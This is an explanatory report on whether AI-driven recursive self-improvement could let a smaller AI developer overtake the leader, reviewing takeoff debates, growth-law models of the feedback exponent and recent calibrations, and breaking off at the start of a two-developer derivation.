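# Could AI self-improvement let a smaller developer overtake the leader quickly?

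## What overtaking means and where the argument comes from

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large models on very many chips, and they use their existing models to help build new ones. The models write code, look for better training methods and run experiments. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. The term leaves open how strong the effect is. Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Its mathematical paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains soon fizzle out or explode.

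If the self-improvement loop is strong, developers may make months of ordinary progress in weeks. Some people think a smaller developer could then pass the leader quickly, while others think the leader would pull away for good.

A developer overtakes the leader when its AI becomes more capable than the leader's, counting any unreleased models that outsiders know about. A smaller developer is one with less compute, less money or fewer staff than the leader. Compute is the processing power of the chips a developer can use for training, experiments and running models. A developer with half the leader's chips counts as smaller even if its AI is almost as capable.

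### The argument and its opposite

The case for fast overtaking has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Present AI systems raise the speed of AI research.
2. A fixed number of months therefore covers more progress than before.
3. A small advantage in growth rate therefore changes the ranking sooner.
4. Some smaller developer has such an advantage.
5. So that developer could pass the leader quickly.

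If a follower is already improving faster than the leader, speeding up both developers' research equally makes the follower overtake sooner. Algorithmic efficiency, for example, doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach a given capability. Suppose the leader is one doubling ahead and adds one doubling a year, while the follower adds 1.2. The follower gains 0.2 doublings a year and catches up after five years. If AI makes both developers progress ten times faster, the follower catches up after six months.

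If the leader has the faster of the two growth rates instead, the same arithmetic widens its lead from one doubling to two in five years, or in six months with the tenfold speed-up. A speed-up that everyone shares only brings the same outcome sooner. The argument for overtaking therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that some smaller developer grows faster than the leader, and recursive self-improvement alone gives no reason to believe that. The smaller developer would have to grow faster for some other reason: better algorithms, quicker purchases of chips, a larger share of compute for research, or an easy way to learn from what the leader has already done.

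Those who expect the leader to pull away also start from the observation that AI speeds up AI research, but they add that each developer uses its own AI, so the developer with the best AI does the fastest research. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) place this view within the "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. On that view, once AI systems do most or all of the research, their ability determines how fast it goes, so any gap can only grow and even a small lead at that point becomes impossible to close. Amadori and colleagues found versions of this idea inside the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a "temporary lead" that a country could turn into a "durable advantage". In a pitch deck, Anthropic told investors that the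 companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles.

This conclusion also requires more than a fast loop. The leader has to keep its best AI to itself, or at least use it long before rivals get it, because a model that anyone can buy speeds up rivals too. Diffusion has to be slow, meaning that little of the leader's knowledge reaches followers through papers, staff moves, released models, copying or theft. Research speed also has to respond strongly to the quality of a developer's AI, which modellers express as a single feedback exponent. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another writer whom Amadori and colleagues quote, lists among the assumptions of the strong version that past a certain point the leader can hold or widen its lead indefinitely, which is already most of the conclusion.

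### What goes into AI progress

Both arguments treat "research speed" as one number, but it depends on several things. Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute produces the model itself. Experimental compute runs the many smaller tests researchers do before risking a large training run on an idea. Inference compute runs finished models, for customers or for the developer's own staff. Research compute is the compute a developer uses to improve its AI rather than to serve customers, and it can differ a good deal between two companies with equal numbers of chips.

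Algorithms are the design of the network, the training procedure and the fixes that keep a large training run stable. Data means text, code, recordings and problems with checkable answers that a model can practise on. Researchers decide what to try and interpret the results.

The ingredients do not replace each other freely. *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is one of the best-known arguments for a fast loop, and it shows how tight the limits are even on optimistic assumptions. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic progress was roughly threefold a year, and imagined the equivalent of 100 million human researchers running on a leading developer's chips. They would make a decade of human progress in a year or less, a tenfold acceleration from about a million times as much research effort. The rest of the effort would be wasted, mostly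 because AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments, and the number of chips for experiments would not have grown.

Aschenbrenner defends the tenfold figure by arguing that AI researchers would get far more out of each experiment. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that a project could save three to ten times its compute by avoiding silly bugs, working the first time and running only the most informative tests. Researchers can also learn much from small experiments. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, came out of a few days' training on eight chips. A tenfold gain in training efficiency lets the same chips run ten times as many experiments.

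If eight chips were once enough for a historic discovery, a smaller developer's lack of chips does not rule out its making the next one. But Aschenbrenner also notes that much compute goes into checking at large scale that an improvement holds up, which is harder on a small compute budget. His friend James Bradbury raised an objection that Aschenbrenner considers perhaps the most compelling. Bradbury asked why academic machine learning, with at least tens of thousands of researchers, adds so little to progress at the frontier if more research effort matters so much. A shortage of chips is plausibly at least part of the answer, and small companies face the same shortage to a lesser degree.

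Automation also changes what it means to have few staff. Forethought sets out a simple relation that recent models of the loop use:

L = C × A

Here L is the amount of AI research labour, C the compute that runs it, and A the computational efficiency of the AI. While humans do the research, a small company can match a much richer rival in talent by hiring a few hundred excellent people. Once AI does the research, the size of the workforce depends on chips. A developer with a third of the leader's compute then needs algorithms three times as efficient to run the same number of AI researchers, and it still has fewer chips for their experiments. So automation may remove one of the smaller developer's advantages, unless that developer already has better algorithms.

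### Three measures of a lead

When people in the industry say that one company is "six months ahead" of another, they can mean different things. The time lag is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current capability. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader is at a given moment. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped improving.

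Suppose that both developers take the same broad test of ability, once now and once a year later, with these made-up results.

| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 100 | 160 |
| Follower's score | 88 | 136 |
| Leader's recent pace | 2 points a month | 8 points a month |
| Follower's present pace | 3 points a month | 6 points a month |
| Time lag | 6 months | 3 months |
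| Capability gap | 12 points | 24 points |
| Catch-up time | 4 months | 4 months |

The time lag is the capability gap divided by the leader's recent pace, and the catch-up time is the same gap divided by the follower's pace. The gap, the time lag and the catch-up time all reach zero at the same moment, so they agree on whether overtaking has happened. Before then, one can halve while another doubles and the third stays the same, so they can disagree on whether overtaking is getting nearer. Much of the dispute between the two conclusions comes from using different measures. For instance, Forethought warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the capability gap to a rival a few months behind, but the time lag could still stay the same or shrink.

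Another weakness of the capability gap is that capability has no agreed scale. Forethought gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks steady in Elo points, the usual rating. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of one player beating another, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. As programs improve, a constant gap in Elo is therefore a widening gap on the basic measure. Time lag and catch-up time do not depend on the scale, because they only require observers to tell when one developer has reached a level that another reached earlier.

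The catch-up time is usually the hardest of the three to observe, because leaders rarely stop. It can be shorter than the time lag, because a follower knows which ideas worked and can copy some of them, or longer, because the follower has fewer chips than the leader had at the same stage.

### From Good to Kokotajlo

The idea of the loop is older than any of the companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good compared machines with people and did not discuss a second ultraintelligent machine, owned by someone else and a few months behind the first.

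The discussion turned to rivals in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether one small project could outgrow everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. The firm keeps its main improvements to itself, repeatedly uses its tools to improve one another in private, and emerges with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson then described a real case that came close. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding and broken up. Hanson explained that even with a good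 founding idea, useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had been too weak to count. To him, the important questions were how fast a competitor's output turns back into an input and how much its earlier wins help it win again. He and Hanson also listed factors that spread competitors apart or hold them together, and the list is still a useful checklist. Unequal resources, cumulative advantage and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen the differences in results. Information leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's inputs narrow them. Hanson observed that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread far more evenly. He attributed their more even spread mainly to information leaking more easily.

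Of the items on that list, cumulative advantage favours whoever is ahead, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices favours whoever gets them right, which might be a small developer. Later restatements made the second idea explicit. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote up, Hanson summarised the case for a sudden takeoff as the belief that human intelligence relies on a fairly small number of algorithms, so that one new insight could improve AI greatly and speed up the finding of the next. Hanson doubted it. Muehlhauser reproduces a list of reasons for doubt, including that the overall design of AI systems has mattered only modestly for performance in 60 years of research, and that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware. If so, a small team relying on a brilliant idea is at a disadvantage, and the owner of the most chips is likely to find the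 good algorithms too.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) tied the question to how long takeoff lasts. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom classed a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A six-month lead decides the contest if takeoff lasts a week but matters little if it lasts thirty years. Bostrom thought the leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, even without a fast takeoff. This was because growth would speed up past a "crossover" point, after which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than outside work does.

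Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on the book, argued that if most of the leading project's improvement before crossover still comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, then a regular critic of sudden-takeoff stories, noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget could raise its productivity 10,000-fold and still have only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano allowed that a company might go from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90% if the world suddenly came to value a resource it had neglected, such as the capacity to do AI research, but thought this unlikely because it requires that hardly anyone sees the change coming.

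All of these exchanges were about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world economy. Overtaking the leader is much easier, because a developer in second place has to pass only one rival and can keep buying chips from the rest of the world and learning from it. Good arguments against a lone project outgrowing the economy therefore do little to show that the ranking among AI companies is stable.

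*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gave the gradual view its standard form. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and that version would already transform the world. His test for a gradual takeoff was whether world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten. On the gradual view, other projects are always close behind the leader, so no single breakthrough can secure the leader's position or put an outsider ahead of everyone else.

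Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the gradual picture but denied that it protects against a runaway leader. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) assumes a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier, so at the faster pace a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. To show how a project could build such a lead, Kokotajlo used a toy model in which projects produce innovations and choose to publish or hoard them. Each project can use all the public innovations plus its own hoard. The project with the biggest hoard innovates slightly faster than the runner-up and moves further ahead, without ever having to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo also did not expect leaks to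 speed up tenfold along with research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, and still took four more years to make its own bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo retracted the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because it confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. If every project hoards all its ideas, the projects are like identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the leader stays three seconds ahead. If the leader instead finds only 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes 90% from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The leader's advantage in distance still grows a little, but its advantage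 in seconds shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. The exception would be a single company that does a large share of the relevant research, perhaps 30%.

The correction removes much of the reason to expect the leader to pull away, but it isn't evidence for fast overtaking. Identical cars with identical drivers never change places, with or without a wind, so the second car can pass only if something about the car or the driver is different.

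### What economists already knew about leapfrogging

Economists have mostly expected technological leads to erode. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) describes the standard view that rivals catch up by investing, imitating and moving their resources, and that the main uncertainty is how long this takes. This explains how a follower can draw level with the leader, but overtaking needs a separate explanation, which three older works offer.

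In a 1983 model of patent races by Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and only the winner gets the patent. If each firm can immediately see how far the other has come, even the smallest head start can decide the race, because the follower knows the leader can always stay in front, expects to lose money, and drops out. But the follower can jump ahead if the leader notices its effort only after a delay, or if the race has several uncertain stages. In those cases the follower stays in and both firms work hard.

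AI development resembles the version of the model in which followers can jump ahead. Companies keep their best models secret for a while, research results arrive unpredictably, and no single patent stops a runner-up from selling its product. This explains why followers keep competing, but not how soon one of them might overtake the leader. The model also implies that if investors became convinced that the first company to automate its research would win everything, they might stop funding the runners-up, which would help make the lead permanent.

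Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an incumbent with a profitable product gains less from a better one than a newcomer does, because the new product replaces the old. If a monopolist earns $10 billion a year and the better product would earn $12 billion, the monopolist gains $2 billion by inventing it and a newcomer gains the full $12 billion. But this assumes that the monopolist keeps the $10 billion if it does nothing. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that an incumbent under threat of entry has a strong reason to invent first, since it could otherwise lose its monopoly. An AI leader with several close rivals faces that kind of threat, so I do not expect it to neglect better models to protect its old ones.

 

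Arrow's reasoning may still apply to how developers allocate chips. A leader with many paying customers gives up revenue for each chip it uses for research instead of serving them, while a developer with few customers gives up less.

Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon asked in 1993 why technological leadership passes from one country to another. In their model, the leading country has long experience with an old technology, which makes it productive and its wages high. A new technology then appears that is better in the long run but at first no better than the old one in experienced hands, so the leader sensibly keeps using the old one. The lagging country, where wages are low, has less to lose by switching. It adopts the new technology, learns by using it, and eventually overtakes the leader. This overtaking happens only if the wage difference is large, the new technology starts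 out unimpressive, experience with the old one is of little use in it, and its eventual advantage is big.

The condition about experience applies least well to AI. Chips, data and skilled researchers remain useful when the method changes, and a large developer can put a small team on an unproven approach without giving up its main one. It can also switch within months of seeing a rival succeed, whereas a country cannot quickly change its wages and industries. Recursive self-improvement makes those months matter more. If a new method gives its first user much faster research, a leader that takes half a year to respond may fall behind by an amount that would have taken several years at the old pace.

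## How strong the feedback from AI to AI research is

The value of a few months' lead depends on how much faster a developer can do research once its AI has improved. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if compute and human staff stay fixed. They also thought the feedback was getting stronger. Their estimate builds on a growth law that economists used long before anyone applied it to AI.

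### From Jones's model to the feedback exponent

The economist Charles Jones proposed the law in 1995 to describe how technology grows:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. β is above zero and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of efficiency lowers the percentage growth rate by about 16%, unless more researchers join.

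Growth in this model always slows if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones attributed steady growth to a rising population, which supplies more and more researchers.

If AI does the research, better algorithms supply the extra researchers. Putting the earlier relation L = C × A into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

An improvement in A now has two effects. It makes the next improvement harder to find, which gives the −β, and it lets the same chips run more researchers, which gives the +λ. The feedback exponent p combines them. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(p−1). As A rises, that rate increases if p is above 1, decreases if p is below 1, and stays the same if p is exactly 1.

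Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| | Papers needed for successive doublings | Months that each doubling takes |
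|---|---|---|
| p below 1 | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| p equal to 1 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| p above 1 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. With p above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. If the pattern in the bottom row never broke down, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. Modellers expect the law to fit for a while and then break down as AI approaches some limit.

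Forethought's researchers usually state the condition for acceleration as λ/β > 1. This is equivalent to p > 1, because p = 1 + λ − β. The ratio is convenient because it is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which researchers can estimate from history. But the ratio alone doesn't determine how fast progress accelerates. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and p is 1.1, while with λ at 0.06 and β at 0.05, the ratio is still 1.2 but p is only 1.01.

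The law also leaves out the possibility that a developer could use its AI to build smarter AI researchers. A higher A means more AI researchers of the same quality, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound.

### The calibration of September 2026

The equation L = C × A holds only if AI does all the research. In 2026 people still did much of it, so doubling algorithmic efficiency did not double research effort. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by m%, the exponent becomes p = 1 + λm − β, and acceleration sustains itself if m × λ/β is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimated λ/β and part of m from published data, then calculated how large the rest of m would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself.

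The estimate of λ/β comes from comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort, meaning staff and compute together. Efficiency was taken to triple each year, based on an earlier estimate, and research effort was assumed to have tripled each year too. Staff at the leading developers had grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If effort and efficiency grow equally fast, λ/β is 1.

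Cunningham and colleagues split m into two links, from algorithmic efficiency to capability and from capability to research effort. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each doubling of training compute was associated with a gain of about 4.5 points. They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, so gaining one point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.

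If λ/β is 1, a developer whose algorithms have become 15% more efficient needs 15% more research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. If a model that is one point better makes research 15% more productive, the developer keeps its pace without hiring anyone or buying chips. If the gain is larger, progress speeds up. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached this threshold if switching models had raised its research productivity by 15%.

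The estimate of the actual gain starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a coding agent that writes and runs programs over many steps. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The feedback therefore had a little more than half the strength it needed.

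The fourfold figure is the weakest part of this calculation. It is the engineers' own guess, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They also cite a survey of technical workers whose answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. Engineers' work is also only one part of research, so making it four times as fast does not make research four times as productive. Finally, the engineers' estimate was published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the uplift and the 16 points do not describe quite the same AI.

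The 9% average could also understate the current effect, because the gain per point may have risen steeply. Cunningham and colleagues expect that each new point now helps research more than earlier points did. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. One of the listed estimates has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make λ/β about 2 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% already exceeds. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

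A rough cross-check supports the cautious reading. Work from 2023 on the trade-off between larger models and longer thinking implies that one index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. One point therefore raises total research effort by that percentage times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Even at 30%, a developer would have to spend about half its research budget on running them for one point to raise total effort by 15%. No developer publishes this share, and it was probably still low when the economists made their calculations.

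In a note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and meant it as a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimates suggest that p is below 1 in mid-2026, but an ordinary change in one input is enough to raise it above 1.

The calibration also holds compute fixed, although developers can spend revenue from better AI on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show how to add this loop but have not yet estimated it. It can sustain an acceleration even when the software loop alone is too weak to do so. Unlike a clever algorithm, it mostly helps developers that already have many paying customers or generous investors.

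### What full automation might do

Eth and Davidson asked what happens once AI can do all of AI research, if the number of chips stays fixed. In the simple law m is then 1, so the outcome depends only on λ/β. The best data they found were for image recognition, where Epoch AI had estimated that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. In related fields, the central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

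These figures leave out most new capabilities and most improvements made after the main training run, so Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because growing compute had let researchers run ever larger experiments, and that help would end if compute stopped growing. There is a separate dispute over whether experimental compute is such a bottleneck. The range of 0.5 to 2 includes values below and above 1, and they concluded that self-sustaining acceleration was fairly likely but far from certain.

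In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned such ranges into probabilities. Their scenario begins when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. They then simulate progress in software, by which they mean every source of AI progress except more compute. Four uncertain quantities drive the simulation:

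| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Doublings of software per doubling of research effort | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of research speed per doubling of the number of AI researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The simulation runs the growth law forward many times, each time with a randomly drawn value for each quantity. In each run, the returns to research fall steadily as software improves, reaching zero when no room for improvement remains. More than three years of AI progress fit into one year in about 60% of the runs, and more than ten years in about 20%. "Years of progress" here means progress at the recent overall rate, half of which came from growing compute.

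Much of the model's input is judgement. Davidson and Houlden started their estimate of the returns to research from the same 1.4 for image recognition, raised it in two steps to 4, and cut it in three steps to 1.2. They estimated the room for improvement partly by guessing how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain. They put little faith in the exact numbers, but they tried other versions of the model. In one, where AI takes over research gradually instead of all at once, the chance of three years of progress in one year stays at about 60%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30%.

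The initial jump in the speed of software progress affects these results more than self-sustaining acceleration does. When Davidson and Houlden count experimental compute as half of research effort, their median values give a p of about 1.05. Each doubling of software then takes 97% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only slowly. But if software progress becomes eight times as fast and software accounts for half of all progress, a developer makes four years of ordinary progress in a year, even if p is exactly 1 and nothing speeds up further. Automating its research a year late would therefore hurt a rival more than a p slightly above 1 would.

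Davidson and Houlden's 60% also applies only if a developer has fully automated its research and never stops for safety work or legal checks. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. If both estimates were right, and if every such system met Davidson and Houlden's description, there would be about a 36% chance that, by the end of 2028, a developer had begun a year in which it would make three years' progress.

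### How long one round of the loop takes

The growth law assumes that feedback is instant, so all the AI researchers improve as soon as an algorithm does. In practice, a developer has to find the improvement, train a new model, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one round of this the generation time. It can be decades for a new way of making chips, months for a new pretraining run (the long main phase of training), or seconds for a change to the software around a finished model.

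Ord proved that growth can head to infinity at a fixed date only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. If successive rounds take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, halving each time, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so only a finite number fit into any period. If rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, growth can still be extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite, however much each round achieves.

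Ord thinks each round of improvement probably has a minimum length, because the loops that take seconds cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. In Ord's scenario, human researchers first produce exponential growth. Growth speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, becomes a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally levels off.

Eth and Davidson had already considered the time that training takes, and argued that a developer can use part of each improvement to shorten it. For example, if algorithms become 30 times as efficient, the developer can cut a training run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulation by making training twice as fast whenever the pace of software progress doubled, which barely changed their two headline probabilities.

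This answers the worry about making three or ten years' progress in one year, but not Ord's point about infinity, because no one has shown how to keep shortening training indefinitely. Ord claims no more than that. If automation made progress ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating it, developers would still make a decade of progress each year. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he did not dismiss the possibility.

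For a race between two companies, it is more useful to know how fast improvement can grow than whether it becomes infinite. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) independently derived a condition much like that of Cunningham and colleagues. A small extra improvement grows from round to round if the feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of research, that is, if the ratio of the two is above 1. A longer delay between rounds does not change this condition, but it limits how fast the improvement can grow. The improvement can grow by at most that ratio in each round, however many chips or researchers a developer adds. With a ratio of 1.2 and six-month rounds, an extra gain of 10 points in capability becomes at most 12 points after half a year and 14.4 after a year, which would give a follower some time to react.

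Burtsev also found that developers who learn from one another can pass the threshold together even if each is below it alone, because an improvement at one company helps a second, whose work later helps the first. In that case, some of the feedback behind the leader's progress comes through its rivals, and the leader would lose that feedback by cutting itself off from them.

### When more researchers stop helping

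Under Jones's law, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor whether the number rises from 100 to 200 or from one billion to two billion. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI and one of Cunningham's co-authors, disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements one after another.

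AI research has similar limits. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips let a developer run more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also need a million useful tasks, and someone would have to combine their results. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a developer can use at once, which rises as developers find better ways to divide and coordinate the work.

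If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the growth law works as before. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. A historical estimate of λ/β below 1 therefore still rules out an explosion with fixed compute, but an estimate above 1 no longer proves that one will happen, because that also depends on how fast the ceiling rises.

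Trammell also gives opposing arguments. AI researchers can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so switching from people to machines could raise the ceiling a great deal at once. They can become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Unlike human researchers, they presumably won't leave to found a competitor, so followers would also lose one way of learning from leaders.

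Nobody has yet measured how many AI researchers a company could usefully run at once. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing at what size they begin to duplicate each other's work. A low limit would help a smaller developer by making the leader's extra chips less useful. If no company could make good use of more than 100,000 AI researchers at once, a leader able to run 300,000 would have little advantage in labour over a follower able to run 100,000, though the leader could still run larger experiments.

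### Losses and growth spurts

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, accepts that AI has become central to building AI but expects friction to cancel much of the gain. Lambert says a runaway loop would need models that can keep improving their successors, larger gains with each generation, and no loss of efficiency along the way. Lambert thinks friction prevents all three, and that more agents and more compute bring more repetition.

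One source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with lower error is not always more useful to people. The best human researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other tasks.

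Most of Lambert's argument fits the growth law. Rising complexity is a reason to expect a high β and repeated work is a reason to expect a low λ, so Lambert is in effect arguing that p is below 1 or soon will be. Lambert also predicted that progress would look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but that depends on the scale used to measure it. With compute fixed, exponential growth in efficiency is a straight line on Epoch's index, so linear progress there would mean a p of 1.

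The evidence since Lambert wrote in March 2026 is mixed. Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with its models', and Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, against 50% for the Claude models of 2025. So the models' judgement is improving, as well as their ability to optimise one number. But when METR researchers had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements at first, then almost no more after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each further 1%. The agents' curve came from a single run, so it is weak evidence about how soon agents run out of ideas in general.

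Cunningham and colleagues describe how both results could hold. AI may speed up some parts of research a great deal and others hardly at all, which would produce growth spurts. Suppose that training a model has two steps that each use half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that step 100 times as efficient cuts total compute to 50.5% of the original, so overall efficiency nearly doubles. Another hundredfold improvement saves less than half a percentage point of the original total. During the spurt, p may be above 1, but it falls once the other step uses nearly all the compute.

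A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves has little room left for improvement. For example, if a program already uses half of what a chip can do, improving the program can at most double its speed on that chip. The spurt could start again if AI learned to improve the remaining step. Cunningham and colleagues think that success at narrow tasks might lead to methods that help more widely.

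Even a short burst of faster progress could change which developer is ahead. When algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it normally takes seven or eight months to double. A follower whose AI doubled it in a few weeks could pass a leader that had the same compute and algorithms several months ahead. The follower could then fall behind again once the leader's AI had made the same improvements.

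## Two developers on the same growth law

Jones's growth law describes a single developer whose AI improves its own algorithms. To study overtaking, suppose that a leader and a follower each grow by the law

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is algorithmic efficiency, p is the feedback exponent, and k stands for δ × C^λ, where δ is research productivity and C is research compute. The derivation below is original to this report, and its starting numbers are invented. It applies the law exactly, even where efficiency becomes infinite. No real developer will reach infinite efficiency, so the date when the formula reaches it is best understood as the date when the leader hits some limit.

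### When only the starting points differ

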